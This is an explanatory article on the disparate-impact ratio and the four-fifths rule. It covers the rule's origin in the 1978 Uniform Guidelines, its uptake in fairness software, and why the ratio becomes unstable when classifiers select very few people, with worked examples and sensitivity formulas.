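# How Small Changes in Classifier Scores Move the Disparate-Impact Ratio When Few People Are Selected

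## What is the disparate-impact ratio, and where does the four-fifths threshold come from?

The disparate-impact ratio is a number between 0 and 1 that compares how often a selection procedure picks members of two groups. It equals 1 when the procedure picks the same share of each group, and it falls towards 0 as one group's selection rate drops relative to the other's. Employers, auditors and software developers compute it for hiring tests, lending models and classifiers in general. A classifier is a program that sorts people into categories such as "interview" and "reject". Many of them treat a ratio below 0.8, or four-fifths, as a sign of adverse impact, the American term for a substantially different selection rate that disadvantages a group.

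The ratio is fairly steady at ordinary selection rates, but when a procedure selects only a few people in a hundred, a slight change in scores can move the ratio from a clear pass to a clear failure while hardly changing the number of people selected.

### Scores, selection rates and two ratios

A classifier gives each applicant a score, and its user sets a threshold that applicants must reach to be selected. A group's selection rate is the number of its members who are selected divided by the number who applied. Suppose an employer scores applicants from 0 to 100 and interviews those who reach 70. If 90 of 200 women and 100 of 200 men reach 70, the selection rates are 45% for women and 50% for men.

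The signed ratio, R, is the selection rate of a named group divided by the selection rate of a named comparison group. For women compared with men, R is 0.45/0.50 = 0.9. For men compared with women it is 0.50/0.45, or about 1.11. The disparate-impact ratio, D, is the smaller of R and its inverse:

D = min(R, 1/R)

Here that gives 0.9, whichever group comes first.

For two groups, D is always the lower rate, p, divided by the higher rate, q. R is p/q if the named group has the lower rate and q/p if it has the higher rate. D is the smaller of R and its inverse, so it is p/q in both cases. D is therefore at least 0.8 exactly when R is between 0.8 and 1.25.

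Because D takes the minimum, it doesn't show which group has the lower rate. Suppose the women's rate in the example rises from 45% to 55% while the men's stays at 50%. R rises from 0.9 to 1.1, but D starts at 0.90, reaches 1 when the rates are equal, and then falls to 0.91. Someone who saw only the first and last values of D would think almost nothing had changed. D also doesn't show the difference between the rates, q minus p. Rates of 4.5% and 5% give a D of 0.9, just as 45% and 50% do, but the groups differ by half a percentage point instead of five.

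### The Uniform Guidelines of 1978

The threshold of 0.8 comes from the American agencies that enforce employment law. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court read it to cover disparate impact, where a requirement looks neutral but falls more heavily on one group, as well as deliberate unequal treatment. Employers at the time widely used tests that had such effects. Raghavan and Kim recount in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* that several federal agencies had each written their own guidance on these tests. In 1978 the main agencies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), agreed on a common text, the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures.

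Under section 4D of that text (EEOC, 1978), the agencies divide each group's selection rate by the rate of the group with the highest one. They generally regard a ratio as evidence of adverse impact if it is below four-fifths, but not if it is above. When there are two groups, D is the lower rate divided by the higher.

The EEOC's *Adoption of Questions and Answers To Clarify and Provide a Common Interpretation* (1979), the agencies' official commentary, contains a worked example. An employer hires 60% of white applicants, 51% of Black applicants, 48% of Hispanic applicants and 45% of American Indian applicants. Dividing the last three rates by 60% gives 85%, 80% and 75%. Only the figure for American Indians indicates adverse impact, because a ratio of exactly 80% passes.

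An employer whose ratio falls below 0.8 has not necessarily broken the law. Under the Guidelines, the employer must validate the procedure by producing evidence that it relates to job performance, justify it in some other way that federal law allows, or switch to a procedure without the adverse impact. Validation is technical and expensive, so employers have had good reason to care whether their ratio reaches 0.8.

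Neither section 4D nor the commentary on it explains why the threshold is 0.8 rather than, say, 0.75 or 0.9. The agencies described it as a rule of thumb for directing their attention to serious discrepancies. They did explain why they preferred a fixed fraction to a test of statistical significance, which calculates how easily chance alone could produce a difference of the observed size. The EEOC observed that when an employer selects few people, even a large real difference will probably fail such a test at the usual 5% level. The EEOC was right about significance tests, but using the ratio instead means applying it to small samples, where one person can change it substantially. The agencies recognized this problem and wrote exceptions to address it.

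### When the agencies set the ratio aside

Under section 4D, a difference too small to fail the four-fifths comparison may still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, or if the employer has discouraged some groups from applying. A larger difference may not count if it is based on small numbers and is not statistically significant, or if a special recruiting drive has made the applicant pool untypical. When the numbers are too small to be reliable, the EEOC allows evidence from a longer period or from the use of the same procedure in similar circumstances elsewhere.

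The 1979 commentary gives an example that the agencies would treat as adverse impact even though the ratio is above four-fifths. Suppose that a ban on applicants with an arrest record disqualifies 10% of Hispanic people and 4% of white people nationwide. The selection rates are 90% and 96%, so the ratio is about 0.94. But Hispanic applicants are two and a half times as likely to be disqualified, and the national sample is large enough to rule out chance. Dividing the white rejection rate by the Hispanic rejection rate gives 0.4. A ratio of rates is sensitive when the outcome it measures is rare, as selection is in a highly selective procedure.

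In one EEOC example, an employer selects three of 20 men and one of 10 women. The rates are 15% and 10%, so the disparate-impact ratio D is 0.67, which is below four-fifths. The agencies would draw no conclusion from only four selections, and would not ask for validation unless other information, such as rates over a longer period, also pointed to adverse impact. In a second example, the employer hires 16 of 80 white applicants and three of 20 Black applicants. The rates are 20% and 15%, so D is 0.75. If the employer had hired one more Black applicant and one fewer white applicant, the Black rate would have been higher. The agencies consider it generally inappropriate to demand evidence or take action when choosing one different person would reverse which group has the higher rate. However, they do consider a lower rate that persists over time to be adverse impact.

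Raghavan and Kim make the same point with two firms that both select 30% of men and 20% of women, one from 100 applicants of each sex and the other from ten. The table shows the effect of one swap in all four cases, where the employer selects one more person from the group with the lower rate and one fewer from the other group. R is the selection rate of the group that initially had the lower rate divided by the selection rate of the other group.

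| Example | Selections | R and D before | R after one swap | D after one swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEOC, four selections | 1 of 10 women, 3 of 20 men | 0.67 | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| EEOC, 19 selections | 3 of 20 Black, 16 of 80 white applicants | 0.75 | 1.07 | 0.94 |
| Raghavan and Kim, small firm | 2 of 10 women, 3 of 10 men | 0.67 | 1.50 | 0.67 |
| Raghavan and Kim, large firm | 20 of 100 women, 30 of 100 men | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

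In the first case the swap makes D worse, and men are now the disadvantaged group. At the small firm D stays the same even though the disadvantage has shifted from women to men, so an auditor who recorded only D would miss the change. Only the large firm's result still holds after the swap.

### From rule of thumb to software metric

Computer scientists took up the ratio in the 2010s. In *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014) formalised the agencies' comparison by defining a data set as having disparate impact if the minority group's rate of favourable outcomes, divided by the majority group's rate, is at most 0.8. This is R with the majority as the fixed comparison group. They wrote that disparate impact is not in itself illegal, since an employer can plead business necessity, and noted in a footnote that their definition ignores statistical significance.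 The definition also leaves out the agencies' exception for small numbers. In its opening version, a ratio of exactly 80% counts as disparate impact, although it passes under the agencies' rule and under a later restatement in the paper.

Feldman and colleagues wanted to use the definition to certify a data set as safe without seeing the algorithms that would be applied to it. If nobody can guess a person's group from the other attributes in the data, no classifier that relies on those attributes can favour a group by much. They measured how well group can be guessed using the balanced error rate, which is the average of the error rates on the two groups and equals one half for blind guessing.

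Suppose a procedure selects a share p of the minority and a larger share q of the majority, and we guess that everyone it selects belongs to the majority and everyone it rejects belongs to the minority. These guesses are wrong for a share p of the minority and a share 1 − q of the majority, so the balanced error rate is (1 + p − q)/2. At the four-fifths boundary, q equals 1.25p and the error rate is 1/2 − p/8. With p at 40%, that is 0.45, a noticeable improvement on the 0.5 expected from blind guessing. With p at 2%, it is 0.4975, which would take a great deal of data to distinguish from 0.5. In one of the papers that brought the ratio into the field, Feldman and colleagues remarked that their bound becomes vacuous as p tends to zero, and that a company might exploit this by enlarging the pool of minority applicants whom it interviews and does not hire.

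The ratio then spread through free software for checking models. Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, surveyed seven such toolkits and commercial products and found that six suggest a threshold of 80%. The open-source ones had at least 600,000 downloads between them. The tutorial for IBM's AI Fairness 360 recommends keeping one minus the smaller of the ratio and its inverse under 0.2, which means that D must exceed 0.8. Aequitas also applies the band from 0.8 to 1.25 to other quantities, including false positive rates, to which the agencies never applied it. Microsoft's Fairlearn offers no threshold, and Watkins and colleagues found a data scientist who looked for one there and then took 80% from IBM's toolkit.

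Watkins and colleagues also criticise the formula. The Guidelines divide by the highest selection rate, whereas the definition that made the ratio familiar in computer science divides by the majority's rate, so the two differ whenever a minority does better than the majority. The computer-science ratio then exceeds 1, and the disparity is not flagged, however far the majority lags. Watkins and colleagues discuss one fix, the symmetrical form min(R, 1/R), which is the quantity D. (They print the upper limit for R as 1/(1 − 0.8), which would be 5; the correct limit is 1/0.8, or 1.25.) For two groups, D is closer to the agencies' comparison than the computer-science definition is.

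### A screening aid and not the legal test

Watkins and colleagues' more serious criticism is that developers confuse a number with a legal finding. Raghavan and Kim describe how courts decide disparate-impact cases in three steps. First, the plaintiff must make a prima facie case, usually with statistics, that a particular practice disproportionately screens out a protected group. The employer may then answer that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even then, the plaintiff can win by pointing to an alternative that would meet the employer's needs and discriminate less. The ratio could at most help with the first step, where courts have mostly used significance tests such as Fisher's exact test and the chi-squared test. In 1988, the Supreme Court remarked that the four-fifths rule had been no "more than a rule of thumb for the courts".

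Both sets of critics conclude that a ratio under four-fifths is neither necessary nor sufficient for a finding of disparate impact. Watkins and colleagues go further and call the metric irrelevant to a legal finding, which seems too strong. Raghavan and Kim cite decisions in which a ratio below four-fifths supported a prima facie case, and others in which judges discounted it because the samples were small. They also note that some courts use it to judge whether a difference matters in practice. The ratio is weak evidence in court, especially when it is calculated from few people. Auditors still rely on it because there are no settled standards, and New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to publish ratios of this kind for automated hiring tools.

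The Guidelines may not last. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281 against disparate-impact liability. On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional because they contemplate liability for disparate effects alone, whatever the employer's likely intent. The opinion criticizes the rules on validation and affirmative action, does not discuss the four-fifths rule, and acknowledges that the Guidelines are "still in effect today". The Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal hiring, then removed references to the Guidelines from its regulations, effective 31 July 2026. Private employers need not change anything yet, according to the law firm NT Lakis (2026), because the EEOC's codification remains valid. The commission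 is close to withdrawing that too, and a proposed rescission has gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Title VII would remain in force without the Guidelines, and Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the statute's disparate-impact provisions still protect qualified workers against unfair barriers, including those that AI systems create.

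Raghavan and Kim also raise an objection that is more about arithmetic than law, and rescission would not resolve it. An employer who hires 2% of white applicants and 1.5% of Black applicants has a ratio of 0.75 and fails. An employer who hires 90% of white applicants and 73% of Black applicants has a ratio of 0.81 and passes. The first employer's hiring rates differ by half a percentage point and the second's by 17 points, and Raghavan and Kim think it far from obvious that the first employer is the greater threat to equal opportunity.

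## Why does the ratio become unstable as both selection rates approach zero?

Raghavan and Kim describe an employer who hires 2% of white applicants and 1.5% of Black applicants. The employer would pass the four-fifths comparison by hiring one more Black applicant in every thousand, which would raise the Black hiring rate to 1.6%. In another of their examples, an employer hires 90% of white applicants and passes with any Black hiring rate from 72% to 100%. The disparate-impact ratio D depends only on the proportion between the two selection rates, so the passing range narrows as the rates fall, and D is undefined when both are zero.

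### A graph of the two selection rates

We can plot a classifier's selection rates for a given pool of applicants as a point in a square, with group A's rate, a, on the horizontal axis and group B's rate, b, on the vertical axis, both running from 0 to 1. The two rates are equal on the diagonal. Medical researchers use the same kind of graph, called a L'Abbé plot, to compare the risk of an event with and without treatment. *Revisiting the relationship between baseline risk and risk under treatment* explains that the treatment has no effect at points on the diagonal of that plot.

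D is the smaller of a and b divided by the larger. Multiplying both rates by the same positive number t makes no difference, because t cancels:

D(ta, tb) = D(a, b)

The points (ta, tb) all lie on one straight line through the origin, where both rates are 0, so D has a single value along each such line. It is 1 on the line a = b, 0.5 on the line b = 2a, and 0 on either axis.

The lines of constant D all meet at the origin, so D has no limit there. A function has a limit at a point if its values approach the same number along every path to that point. If we start with rates of 45% and 50% and keep halving both, D stays at 0.9, but if we start with 10% and 50%, it stays at 0.2. For any k from 0 to 1, the line a = kb gives D = k at points as close to the origin as we like. Along the curve a = b², D equals b, so it falls to 0 even though the gap between the two rates also shrinks to 0.

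Someone who knows only that both rates are below 0.1% therefore knows nothing about D, but does know that the rate difference is below 0.1 percentage points. Yeh, Metevier and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing the Relationship Between Difference and Ratio-Based Fairness Metrics*, derive the general connection between the two measures. With p as the lower rate and q as the higher one, it is

1 − D = (q − p)/q

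A rate difference of one percentage point is compatible with any D from 0 (rates of 0% and 1%) to 0.99 (rates of 99% and 100%). Yeh and colleagues give an example using false positive rates, the shares of people whom a model wrongly flags. Rates of 1% and 2% differ by only one percentage point, but their ratio is 0.5, so members of one group are twice as likely to be wrongly flagged. A minimum value of D does limit the rate difference, which cannot exceed a fifth of the higher rate if D is at least 0.8.

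The points where D is at least 0.8 form a wedge around the diagonal, between the lines b = 0.8a and b = 1.25a. The wedge narrows to a point at the origin. If group A's selection rate is 50%, group B's can be anywhere from 40% to 62.5%, a range of 22.5 percentage points. If group A's rate is 2%, group B's has to be between 1.6% and 2.5%, a range of 0.9 percentage points.

D depends only on the relative size of the two rates, so it can also improve while a model's decisions change drastically for everyone. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) applied a fairness constraint to models that had already been trained, including one that predicts which agricultural borrowers will default. In that model, the ratio of the flagging rate for partnerships to the rate for corporations went from 0.653 to 1.042, which is close to parity. But the share of borrowers flagged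 rose from about 2% to between 16% and 19% for every type of business, although only 5% of borrowers default. In another lending data set, the predicted default rate rose from under 4% to about 40% in every income quartile. *No-Free-Fairness* (2026) presents the same property as an advantage, because it lets a threshold such as 0.8 carry over from one application to another.

### The ridge where the rates are equal

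When one group's selection rate overtakes the other's, D switches abruptly from rising to falling. If group A's rate is 2%, each increase of 0.1 percentage points in group B's rate raises D by 0.05 just before the rates meet and lowers it by nearly as much just after. If group A's rate is 50%, the same increase raises or lowers D by only about 0.002.

On a three-dimensional plot, D has a sharp ridge along the diagonal, where the two selection rates are equal, and the sides of the ridge get steeper towards the origin. The signed ratio R has no such ridge because it passes smoothly through 1 as the group with the higher selection rate changes.

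The disparate-impact ratio D is the lower selection rate divided by the higher, so it can't exceed 1. When two groups have equal true rates, an error in either direction lowers D and makes the classifier look less equal than it is, so opposite errors do not cancel out. Suppose both true rates are 2%, and an auditor's estimate for group B is off by 0.2 percentage points. If the estimate is too low, D is 1.8/2 = 0.90. If it is too high, D is 2/2.2 = 0.91.

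### How far D moves when the rates move

Away from the diagonal, we can find the sensitivity of D = p/q by differentiating it with respect to each rate:

∂D/∂p = 1/q

∂D/∂q = −p/q² = −D/q

A small change in the lower rate therefore changes the ratio D by 1/q times as much, where q is the higher rate. A small change in q changes D by D/q times as much, in the opposite direction. Since D is at most 1, the lower rate has at least as much influence as the higher one. Both effects grow as q shrinks. Raising the lower rate by one percentage point adds 0.02 to D when q is 50%, but 0.5 when q is 2%.

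When both selection rates are near zero, D is unstable only under changes of a fixed absolute size, such as half a percentage point. Proportional changes have the same effect at every level. Raising the lower rate by a tenth of its value raises D by a tenth, whether the rate was 40% or 0.4%, as long as it remains the lower of the two. How much a change in scores changes the rates depends on how many people score near the threshold.

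Suppose that each rate can move by up to η (eta). D falls furthest if the lower rate drops by η and the higher rate rises by η. The fall is then

p/q − (p − η)/(q + η) = η(p + q)/(q(q + η)) = η(1 + D)/(q + η)

This holds as long as η is no larger than p. If η is larger, the lower rate can reach 0, and D then falls to 0. If the rates move towards each other instead, D rises by η(1 + D)/(q − η), as long as η is at most half the gap between them. A larger η can reverse which group has the lower rate.

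The table applies this to two classifiers that both start with D = 0.9 and whose selection rates each move by half a percentage point (η = 0.005).

| | Higher rate of 50% | Higher rate of 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Starting rates | 45% and 50%, D = 0.90 | 1.8% and 2%, D = 0.90 |
| Lower rate falls, higher rate rises | 44.5% and 50.5%, D = 0.88 | 1.3% and 2.5%, D = 0.52 |
| Lower rate rises, higher rate falls | 45.5% and 49.5%, D = 0.92 | 2.3% and 1.5%, D = 0.65, order reversed |

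For the classifier with high selection rates, the disparate-impact ratio D stays between 0.88 and 0.92. For the one with low rates, D can fall to 0.52, a clear failure. If the low rates move the other way, D rises to 1 when the two groups' rates are equal and then drops to 0.65, which is also a failure, but with the other group at a disadvantage.

These are worst cases, in which the two rates move in opposite directions. If both fall by η, as they might when an employer raises the threshold slightly, D falls by only η(1 − D)/(q − η). For example, rates of 1.8% and 2% would become 1.3% and 1.5%, and D would fall from 0.90 to 0.87, which still passes. A change that affects the groups differently can lower D much more than one that affects them equally.

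The formulas also show why *both* rates have to be small for D to be unstable. If a classifier selects 0.2% of one group and 50% of the other, D is 0.004. Moving each rate by up to half a percentage point can raise D to 0.7/49.5, or about 0.014, or lower it to 0. Even when the lower rate more than triples, D stays close to zero and the classifier clearly fails the four-fifths test. R can change much more. If the rarely selected group is the comparison group, the same movement that raises D to 0.014 reduces R from 250 to about 71. An auditor who tracked R would see a large change that has no effect on the verdict.

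### The flip margin

An auditor usually wants to know whether an error in the rates could change the verdict. For a ratio that passes, we can set the worst case equal to 0.8 and solve for η:

(p − η)/(q + η) = 0.8

η = (p − 0.8q)/1.8 = q(D − 0.8)/1.8

This is the flip margin, the smallest movement in both rates that brings D down to the four-fifths threshold. If D is already below the threshold, the rates have to move towards each other, and the margin is q(0.8 − D)/1.8. If only the lower rate moves, it has to move 1.8 times as far.

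With D at 0.9, the flip margin is 2.8 percentage points when the higher selection rate is 50%, but about 0.11 percentage points when it is 2%. Suppose each group has 1,000 applicants. An employer who selects 450 from the first group and 500 from the second could select 27 fewer from the first and 27 more from the second and still pass, with a D of 0.803. An employer who selects 18 and 20 would still pass with one fewer from the first and one more from the second (17/21 = 0.81), but would fail with two fewer and two more (16/22 = 0.73).

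Raghavan and Kim's two employers both have narrow flip margins because their ratios are close to 0.8. But the margin is only 0.06 percentage points for the employer who hires 2% and 1.5% of the two groups, while it is ten times as wide, at 0.56 points, for the employer who hires 90% and 73%.

A passing ratio has its largest flip margin, q/9, when D = 1, so even perfect equality gives little protection when q is small. If the rates could be wrong by half a percentage point, a pass can be secure only if the higher rate is above 4.5%. A failing ratio has its largest margin, 4q/9, when D = 0, so a failure can be secure against the same error only if the higher rate is above about 1.1%. When both rates are below about 1.1%, an error of half a point could overturn any verdict, including one based on a D of 0 or 1.

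### What to do with zero divided by zero

If a classifier selects nobody from either group, D is 0/0. D has no limit as both selection rates approach zero, so nearby values give no basis for assigning D a particular value in this case, and researchers and programmers have chosen different ones.

When both selection rates are zero, Yeh and colleagues define 1 − D as 0, which makes D equal to 1, or parity. Briscoe and Gebremedhin (2024), in *Facets of Disparate Impact*, record the result as "not a number" but then treat it as 1, reasoning that equal selection rates suggest an absence of bias. This is a reasonable description of the decisions, since nobody was selected, but a less reasonable prediction of how the classifier will treat the groups once it starts selecting people.

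When IBM's AIF360 toolkit has to divide by zero, it returns 0 and issues a warning unless the user has set it to return 0 or 1. The same model can therefore have a perfect score under Yeh and colleagues' definition and the worst possible score in AIF360. The toolkit treats every zero denominator this way, and it divides the unprivileged group's selection rate by the privileged group's. So if a model selects some unprivileged people and no privileged people, the default result is again 0. A user who missed the warning would conclude that the model was severely biased against the unprivileged group, even though it had selected people only from that group.

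Fairlearn avoids that mistake by dividing the lowest selection rate by the highest, so the denominator is zero only if nobody in any group is selected. Its function has no setting for this case, and the documentation does not specify a result. The documentation does cover the separate case of a combination of subgroups with no members, whose value Fairlearn records as missing.

Amazon's SageMaker Clarify reports the signed ratio. AWS's *Disparate Impact (DI)* gives the ratio's range as zero to infinity but has no rule for a zero denominator. The overview in AWS's *Post-training Data and Model Bias Metrics* specifies when another measure, generalized entropy, is undefined, but has no such note for disparate impact. In the underlying code, Amazon's *src/smclarify/bias/metrics/common.py* includes a division helper that returns 0 for 0/0 and infinity for any positive number divided by zero. Several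 metrics in that file use the helper, but the disparate-impact metric does not. A ratio that used it would again give the worst score to a model that selected nobody.

The R package fairmodels returns a missing value instead, to avoid showing false information, according to a reply to a user in the GitHub issue *Fairmodels produce issue for output variable as protected variable*. This is the best of these conventions, because a classifier that selects nobody provides no evidence for a pass or a fail.

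### One more selection in each group

Briscoe and Gebremedhin show that the assumed value of 1 can mean little. Their example is modelled on *Ricci v. DeStefano*, the 2009 case in which the Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven for discarding a firefighters' promotion test because of racial differences in its results. In their version, an employer tests six people from one group and 18 from another. If it uses the results, it promotes one of the six and eight of the 18, so R is 0.375. If it discards the test, it promotes nobody, and Briscoe and Gebremedhin take R to be 1.

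They then add one qualified person to each group and have the employer promote both. The rates become 1/7 and 1/19, and R rises from 1 to 2.71. D falls from 1 to 0.37, almost exactly its value when the employer used the test, but the larger group is now at a disadvantage.

The jump comes partly from the convention. Had Briscoe and Gebremedhin followed AIF360's default, R would have gone from 0 to 2.71. The groups are also so small that one promotion in each raises the rates to 14% and 5%, and even the rate difference grows from zero to nine percentage points. Larger groups isolate the effect of low rates better. If an employer selects one person out of 600 and one out of 1,800, the rates differ by only about 0.1 percentage points, but R is 3. If it selects two more people from the larger group, R is 1. If it selects nobody from the smaller group and one person from the larger, R is 0.

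Briscoe and Gebremedhin use the example to argue for their own measure, the Objective Fairness Index. For each group, the index subtracts the number of people wrongly rejected from the number wrongly selected and divides the result by the group's size. It then subtracts one group's result from the other's. The two extra promotions move the index only from 0.22 to 0.23. It is steadier because it divides by group size, which is never zero, but it measures something different because it depends on who was qualified.

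### How often a measure has no value

The ratio of two selection rates is undefined when the rate in the denominator is zero. Briscoe, Kepler and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Accountability in Small Data*, counted the undefined cases for 21 measures over every possible confusion matrix, a table of a classifier's correct and incorrect decisions. For a group of n people, where n is at least 1, the selection rate is always defined, but precision, the share of selected people who were actually qualified, is undefined in the n + 1 matrices where the classifier selects nobody. R is undefined in the same n + 1 cases if the group is the comparison group.

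In *Properties of fairness measures in the context of varying class imbalance*, Brzezinski, Stachowiak and colleagues (2024) generated all 553,270,671 ways to divide 56 people between two groups, qualified or not, and selected or not, and calculated six fairness measures for each. They used differences between the groups instead of ratios, partly because differences are less prone to division by zero. The difference in selection rates was undefined only when one group was empty. The difference in the share of *qualified* people selected was often undefined when few people were qualified. When one group was very small, "undefined" was the most common result for four of the six measures.

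Brzezinski and colleagues did not count ratios, but their method makes this easy. In about 1.1% of the 553 million cases, nobody in the comparison group is selected, so R is undefined. In about 0.006%, nobody in either group is selected, so D is undefined. These percentages are low because the method treats every case as equally likely, and most cases involve plenty of selections. They would understate the problem for a classifier designed to select one person in a hundred. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) reports that the ratio for individual articles of law was undefined or extreme whenever a group had few positive predictions.

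Brzezinski and colleagues' experiment with real data probably also includes such a case. They trained six types of classifier to predict high incomes, using samples of 1,100 people and varying the share who actually had high incomes. When that share was 1%, a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the majority among the most similar training examples, did exactly as well as guessing in all 50 runs. A classifier gets that result by giving everyone the same prediction, and with so few high earners to copy, the prediction was almost certainly "low income". No women or men would then have been selected in any run, so the difference between their selection rates would have been zero and D would have been 0/0.

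## How far does a small change in scores move the ratio?

When both selection rates are low, a slight change in either can change D a lot. Retraining a model, adding noise or rounding changes people's scores, but a selection rate changes only when some of those people cross the threshold. The effect on D therefore depends on how many people score close to the threshold, relative to how many the classifier already selects.

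### From scores to selection rates

Suppose every score in a group rises by a small amount δ while the threshold stays at t. Members who had scored between t − δ and t are now selected, and no one else's outcome changes. The newly selected members make up about f(t) × δ of the group, where f(t) is the density of the group's scores at the threshold, meaning the share of the group per unit of score.

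If the threshold is 70 and 0.5% of a group scores between 69 and 70, raising everyone's score in the group by one point raises its selection rate by half a percentage point. That increases the number of people selected by 1% if the rate was 50%, but by 25% if it was 2%.

Dividing the change by the selection rate, S(t), gives the proportional change, which for small shifts is the change in the rate's natural logarithm:

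change in ln S ≈ f(t)/S(t) × δ = h × δ

The quotient h is the hazard rate. The logarithm of R is the difference between the logarithms of the two groups' selection rates. If group A's scores shift by δ_A and group B's by δ_B, then

change in ln R ≈ h_A δ_A − h_B δ_B

If only group A's scores change, ln R changes by h_A δ_A. If two groups have identical score distributions and one shifts up by δ while the other shifts down by δ, ln R rises or falls by 2hδ, and D falls from 1 to about e^(−2hδ). Shifting both groups' scores by the same amount is equivalent to moving the threshold and changes R only if the groups' hazard rates differ.

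The term "hazard rate" comes from engineering. *Log-concave Probability and its Applications* (Bagnoli and Bergstrom, 2004) defines it as a machine's chance of breaking down at a certain age, given that it has lasted that long. Here the score takes the place of age, so the hazard rate measures how concentrated the selected people are right at the threshold, where a slight rise in the threshold would exclude them.

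### The same shift under five score distributions

For normal scores, the hazard rate per standard deviation equals the average score of the selected people, measured in standard deviations above the group's mean. Animal breeders call this average the selection intensity and use it to predict the performance of the animals they select as parents, according to *9.5 Selected proportion and selection intensity* in Groen Kennisnet's online breeding guide. The table in the guide's *9.5.1 Appendix* puts it at 0.798 when breeders select 50% of animals, 1.755 at 10%, 2.665 at 1% and 3.960 at 0.01%. The hazard rate rises only about fivefold from 50% to 0.01%, while the selection rate falls by a factor of 5,000.

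If two groups of 1,000 people have the same normal distribution of scores, shifting one group up and the other down by 0.05 standard deviations lowers D more when fewer people are selected. On a test with a standard deviation of 15 points, each shift is three-quarters of a point. A classifier that selected 50% of each group before the shift now selects about 520 and 480 people, and D is 0.92. At 10%, it selects about 109 and 92 on average, and D is 0.84. At 1%, the averages are 11.4 and 8.7, and D is 0.77. In this last case, the shift changes the decision for little more than one person per thousand, but it lowers D from 1 to a failing value.

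The number of people who cross the threshold falls from about 20 per thousand in each group at a 50% selection rate to 1.3 per thousand at a 1% rate. That is a 15-fold drop, while the selection rate drops 50-fold. For normal scores, D reaches 0.8 when the two groups' means are 0.28 standard deviations apart at a selection rate of 50%, 0.13 at 10% and 0.08 at 1%.

The ratio moves much more when scores are uniform, meaning spread evenly from 0 to 1. Bagnoli and Bergstrom give the hazard rate of uniform scores at x as 1/(1 − x). With the threshold at x, the selection rate is 1 − x, so the hazard rate is one over the selection rate. It is 2 at a selection rate of 50% and 100 at 1%, and it grows without limit as the selection rate approaches zero. If one group's scores rise by 0.005 and the other's fall by 0.005, two selection rates of 50% become 50.5% and 49.5%, for a D of 0.98. The same shifts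 turn two rates of 1% into 1.5% and 0.5%, for a D of 0.33.

Logistic scores follow a bell curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal curve. With a scale parameter of 1, their hazard rate is one minus the selection rate, so it approaches 1 as selection gets stricter. Exponential scores have the same hazard rate at every threshold. Pareto scores have a power-law tail: the share of people scoring at least x is x^(−β) for some positive β. Their hazard rate is β/x, which falls as the threshold rises.

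Each pair of groups in the table starts at parity and then gets opposite shifts of 0.05 standard deviations, so that the distributions are comparable. The Pareto scores have β = 3.

| Distribution of scores | D from 50% | D from 10% | D from 1% | D from 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| Normal | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| Logistic | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Exponential | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
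| Pareto | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.97 |

At a selection rate of 50%, the ratio is most stable for uniform scores and least stable for Pareto scores, but at 1% the order is reversed. The effect of a low selection rate therefore depends on how the scores are distributed, and for some distributions it makes the ratio more stable. This happens when the tail is long enough that the share of people moved across the threshold by a small score change shrinks faster than the selection rate.

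Bagnoli and Bergstrom prove a result that helps predict which case applies. If the logarithm of the density is concave, meaning that its graph never bends upwards, the hazard rate never falls as the threshold rises. Uniform, normal and logistic scores meet this condition. Lognormal scores, whose logarithms are normal, do not, and their hazard rate rises over one range and falls over another.

If nobody can score above 1, the selection rate must fall to zero within a finite distance as the threshold rises, so the hazard rate must grow without limit somewhere on the way. This doesn't rule out using a classifier whose score is a probability, because the same shift in probability changes the odds much more near 1 than near the middle of the scale. Going from 0.98 to 0.99 roughly doubles the odds, from 49 to 1 to 99 to 1, whereas going from 0.50 to 0.51 raises them by only 4%.

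Rewriting every score and the threshold as log-odds changes nobody's decision. The hazard rate and the size of the shift both change, but their product stays the same. The effect on D depends on the scale on which the perturbation has a roughly constant size. This matters for Pareto scores, whose logarithms are exponentially distributed, because a given *percentage* change in the scores has the same effect wherever the threshold is. If one group's scores rise by 1% and the other's fall by 1%, with β = 3, D is 0.94 at any selection rate low enough for the formula to apply.

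### Shifts, noise and worst cases

Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, also shifts everyone in a group by the same amount, to model a biased judge who adds a fixed amount to one group's scores and subtracts it from the other's. Arbuzov separates this persistent bias from noise, which changes with every judgment. The distinction matters to an employer who hopes to steady the ratio by averaging several models' scores. In Arbuzov's model, averaging twelve judges reduces their noise to 0.29 of one judge's. But if their individual biases have a correlation of 0.9, averaging reduces those biases only about as much as it would with 1.1 independent judges, and it doesn't reduce any bias that all twelve share.

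Independent noise affects the selection rates much less than a shift of the same size, because it lifts some people over the threshold and drops others below it. If a group's density is the same on both sides of the threshold, these changes cancel on average. In the upper tail of a bell curve, more people score just below the threshold than just above it, so noise adds a few more people to the selected group than it removes.

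For normal scores with a standard deviation of 1, adding independent noise with a standard deviation of σ (sigma) increases the standard deviation to √(1 + σ²). A threshold that was t standard deviations above the mean is then only t/√(1 + σ²) standard deviations above it. If two identical groups both have a selection rate of 1%, adding noise with a σ of 0.05 to one group's scores lowers D from 1 to 0.99. Raising that group's scores by 0.05 instead lowers D to 0.88. The effect of noise grows roughly with the square of σ, so it isn't always negligible. With a σ of 0.3 in one group, D stays at 1 when the starting rate is 50%, but falls to 0.91 when it is 10% and 0.77 when it is 1%.

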